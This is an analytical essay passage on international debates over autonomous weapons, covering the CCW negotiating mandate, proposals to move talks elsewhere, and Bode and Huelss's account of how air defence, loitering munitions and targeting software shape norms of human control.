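Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put "civilians and humanity at risk". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Guterres had wanted governments to begin negotiating a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but they missed that deadline.

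Each side had a reason to read the result as it did, since a host wants its conference to succeed and campaigners need to keep up the pressure. The Swiss reading has some support, because the previous mandate asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument", and the group must now work on the instrument itself. But NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) notes that the resulting rules could be optional. Russia and the United States can each still block a binding protocol in 2028, so the new mandate changes very little on the point that divided the conference.

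### The case for leaving

Several groups concluded that the CCW had been given enough time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, put "We must take the issue elsewhere" in the headline of *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), and Løvold agreed. One alternative is a separate process for willing governments, like the one that banned landmines. Another is the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. On 29 October, 163 countries voted there for a resolution on the subject, which Løvold took as a sign of broad political support.

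The General Assembly has previously adopted a treaty by vote after states failed to reach consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also convened the conference that in 2017 adopted the nuclear weapons ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably fare more like the nuclear ban, because its opponents include countries that lead in developing the weapons. Voting for a resolution also commits a government to much less than ratifying a treaty does.

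How ready supporters are to leave depends partly on who counts as a supporter. Thirty states backed a ban in 2020, and 98 backed a binding instrument in 2026. That is about half of the UN's members, well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading by itself. But part of the growth may reflect a milder demand, because a government can support a binding instrument that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others without supporting a complete ban. That would support Rosert and Sauer's second proposal, though nobody has shown that the change of demand won the extra support.

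Meeting the threshold also requires influential states. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW because supporters were too few and no government was leading them. There are now enough supporters, and the seven countries behind the October proposal provide some leadership. Three of them belong to the European Union, where Austria was once alone in supporting a ban. By Rosert and Sauer's tests, the case for leaving is considerably stronger than it was. But none of the seven is a major military power, whereas France and Britain supported the landmine treaty.

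## How do Bode and Huelss think military practice makes norms?

Armed forces will keep buying, testing and using weapons while diplomats negotiate a treaty, whichever forum governments choose. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss think soldiers and engineers set norms in the process, usually without meaning to and mostly out of public view. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they present this as a correction to the standard account, in which campaigners spread a norm by persuading governments.

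They make two criticisms of that account. One is that scholars look for new norms only where people argue in public, at conferences or in campaigns. Armies used chemical and nuclear weapons before governments stigmatised them, yet researchers have studied mainly the debates that followed, rather than how people came to think the weapons were appropriate to use. The other is that scholars study only fundamental norms, which concern what is morally or legally right. Armies also have standards of what works and what is normal, such as efficiency, obedience to orders and keeping their own troops alive. Bode and Huelss call these procedural norms.

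Each kind of norm has its own sphere. In the legal-public sphere, people judge an action by the law, human rights and whether someone is accountable for it. In the procedural-organisational sphere, members of an organisation ask whether the action works and whether it followed the chain of command. A navy that automates a ship's gun because missiles arrive too fast for the crew to respond has acted appropriately by its own standards, whatever the public might think. The norms of the two spheres can also coincide, and often do on protecting a country's own soldiers.

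Earlier research usually treated procedures as a way to carry out fundamental norms, with little moral content of their own. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also determine what a fundamental norm means, and that few people notice this because few people argue about procedures.

### From a routine to a standard

The process begins when an armed force adopts a design or routine because it solves a problem. With autonomous weapons, the problem is often speed. A remotely operated weapon has to send data to a person and wait for a command over a link that an enemy can disrupt. Software that makes the decision without waiting for a command avoids the delay.

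Other armed forces then follow, because they do not want to fall behind rivals or allies. In 2011 Britain's defence ministry already worried that its "conceptual thinking lags behind the art of the currently possible". As more crews train on such systems and use them, the arrangement comes to seem normal. Finally, it defines how much control is enough to satisfy a general principle such as meaningful human control, which does not specify this. If navies everywhere consider a few seconds to cancel an attack sufficient, that is what human control means in practice, even though no government proposed it as a rule.

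Some procedural norms work against autonomy. Armed forces depend on command and dislike giving it up, and the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after investing heavily in them. Bode and Huelss also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer's warning of a nuclear attack as a false alarm. Based on what armed forces are developing, they still expect the pressure for autonomy to prevail, though the mechanism does not guarantee it.

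### Drones and customary law

In 2018 Bode and Huelss had little direct evidence about autonomous weapons, so they illustrated their argument with armed drones, which people operate remotely. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States relied increasingly on drones to kill suspected terrorists abroad. Drones put no American troops at risk and were supposed to allow "surgical" strikes. These procedural advantages also appealed to the public, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes. Bode and Huelss conclude that the programme set a precedent for when a government may kill, and that other governments can now exploit it.

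Bode and Huelss argue that a practice can change what governments regard as acceptable well before it could count as customary international law, or without ever doing so. Customary law binds states without a treaty, but it requires widespread and consistent practice, together with a belief that the law requires or allows that practice. Bode and Huelss say drone strikes met neither condition.

In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) develops this idea by distinguishing the legal order from the normative order. The legal order consists of treaties, resolutions and established custom. The normative order also includes accepted interpretations of the law and unspoken understandings. When the two diverge, governments may gradually interpret humanitarian law differently, or the law may formally stay the same while armed forces follow other norms.

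Her claim about drones is also more cautious than the 2018 article's. Most governments, including the American one, publicly condemned targeted killing before 2001. Since then only a handful have practised it regularly, mainly the United States and Israel, and many others have said nothing about it. The controversy over the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 suggests to her that the norm against assassinating state officials largely survives. In her view targeted killing has become more acceptable only against terrorists and other non-state groups. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than the original one, and because it concerns whom a government may kill, it is little evidence of how much control an operator must keep.

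### The operator in an air defence engagement

Air defence systems provide more direct evidence. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) use them as the main case for what they call "silent norm-making". SIPRI estimated in 2017 that 89 states operated such systems. Much of the research is in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021), a report that catalogued 28 systems and studied five failures in detail. Bode and Watts published it with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, and they support a treaty.

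In an engagement, radar detects an object and a computer calculates its speed and path. The computer compares these with known flight routes, and some systems also use a signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The computer then ranks the threats. The operator must approve the launch or, in automatic mode, can only stop it, often with just a few seconds to decide. Bode (2025) explains in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that this is hard because operators have little to do for long periods, then must suddenly judge a situation they have not been following closely, using classifications they may not understand.

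Even a few minutes may not be enough. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship and killed 37 sailors, and the navy had since given its captains more freedom to use force. During the fighting, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and appeared on radar at 10:47. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and sent warnings, probably on channels that its pilot was not monitoring.

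Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then automatically changed the label to 4131. The old number went to an American plane landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. His crew told him that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Bode and Watts think the switch of labels helped cause this mistake. The system displayed the climb correctly, but the officer who should have checked did not. At 10:51 the captain decided to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

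Aegis could not fire on the airliner without the captain's decision, so he was formally in full control. But he had false information and four minutes to discover the error. Some analysts draw the opposite lesson, that the crew trusted the machine too little, since the crew overlooked what it displayed. Bode and Watts answer that the cause was the complexity of the interaction between people and machine. That is plausible, but it would fit almost any accident involving a computer.

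The frigate USS Sides received the same radar data but had no Aegis system, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. A correct judgement was therefore possible, but comparing the two ships does not prove that Aegis caused the mistake, because the Vincennes was in a gunfight and its crew believed the aircraft was heading straight for them.

The other failures were the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020, and two incidents in the 2003 Iraq war in which American Patriot systems fired on friendly aircraft. From the five cases and the catalogue, Bode and Watts infer an unspoken norm that accepts a reduced human role as appropriate. They would instead require an operator to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, to know what is happening around it,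 and to be able to question its output.

### Loitering munitions and software that suggests targets

By April 2023, at least 15 militaries had loitering munitions such as the Harpy. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A 50-kilometre range covers an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres. Operators may not know the exact target at launch, and civilians can move into the area before the munition strikes.

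Most manufacturers say that humans supervise these weapons, but Bode found that many seem able to attack without supervision. The Turkish Kargu-2 is the most disputed case. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in March 2020 to attack militias autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission. Before the UN report appeared, however, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", though this does not settle which mode anyone used in Libya.

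Bode's third group of systems is decision-support software, which sorts through intelligence and suggests targets or courses of action. It does not fire weapons, and people make the decisions. The cases with the most public reporting are the American Project Maven and systems used in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Bode worries that people trust a computer's output over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias, and that they tend to prefer action to waiting. Faster software also leaves them less time to think. A person who approves a suggested target still selects it, at least formally, so this software falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The evidence is weaker than for air defence because Bode has to treat a few well-reported cases as representative of programmes that are mostly secret.

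### What diplomats say about existing weapons

Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, distinguishes norms that delegates discuss in public from norms that emerge as people design weapons, train crews and operate the systems. She examined how the two interact in the CCW's expert group, whose meetings she observed from 2017 to 2021. Delegates ignored existing weapon systems, distanced themselves from them by treating autonomous weapons as a future problem, or praised them as examples of good human control without examining whether that control was any good.

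Campaigners sometimes did the same. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx naval gun "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". It reasoned that they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and not people, and let a person override them. Bode and Watts quote this to show how little scrutiny air defence receives. The quotation is also some of their best evidence, because in it a leading opponent of autonomous weapons calls the existing arrangement acceptable. Most of their material shows only that the arrangement exists.

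In June 2026, Bode (2026) told a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva that human control can become "nominal". She noted that the expert group's latest draft contained measures apparently meant to prevent this. If she is right, delegates have begun to consider the quality of human control, which they previously took for granted.

Bode recommended that operators cross-check a system's output against other intelligence and have a way to report problems to its developers. She also recommended that armed forces keep records that pass concerns along the chain of command. When engineers design a system, they settle much of what an operator will be able to understand or question. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use.

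### A norm or only a habit?

The number of states with air defence systems shows only that they share a habit, not that they follow a norm. Commuters share a habit when they take the same train every morning, but queuing for it is a norm because they would object to someone who pushed in. Navies that face the same fast missiles could arrive at similar designs independently, without any shared idea of what is appropriate.

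Bode accepts that not every practice produces a norm. In her 2023 law article, she says a practice's weight depends on how many states perform it and which ones. She also defines norms broadly enough to include what people come to see as normal. This lets her study standards that nobody writes down, but it makes her claim hard to test, because if anything common and useful counts as appropriate, every successful military routine is a norm.

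The accidents do not solve this problem, because Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster and so cannot show how often operators exercise control successfully. The US Navy also seems to have treated the Vincennes case as a breach of a standard. It regarded the mistaken identification as a disgrace, and a seven-year research project led to changes in the Aegis displays. Bode and Watts reply that such failures have led to adjustments but no serious reconsideration of whether more automation is desirable. This reply is stronger than the accident evidence, since armed forces that keep automating after they know the risks reveal something about what they accept.

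Manufacturers' claims are an even weaker guide to what armies do. Bode and Huelss themselves cite an observation that arms companies exaggerate autonomy in their marketing and play it down before the UN. But the contrast suggests that STM expected customers to value autonomy and the public to condemn it, as one would predict if armies and the public apply different standards.

A government can also use these systems while rejecting the standard that Bode draws from them. It might let Phalanx shoot down missiles automatically but insist that a person choose every human target. The campaign's reasons for accepting air defence allow this distinction. Bode's treatment of silence further weakens her inference. She calls governments' silence on targeted killing ambiguous, yet in the same article she counts delegates' failure to discuss air defence as helping to affirm the emerging norm.

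### Control before launch

Others dispute how much the moment of firing matters. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that commanders can keep control of a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision if they limit its operations and targets beforehand. A book review from the Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar view among practitioners, who say the machine merely carries out the commander's decision to deploy it. Neither is a direct reply to Bode and Huelss, but if this view is right, humans may still be in control even when an operator has only seconds to intervene.

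Bode and Watts consider what happens between operator and machine decisive, though they do not deny that advance limits matter. Which matters more probably depends on the weapon. A gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a ship leaves little for an operator to decide, so its commander can settle most questions in advance. Advance limits are less reliable for a munition that searches for people for six hours, because the commander cannot know who will enter the area. Decisions made in advance can also reduce control, as in the Vincennes case, where the navy had loosened its rules on the use of force before the airliner took off.
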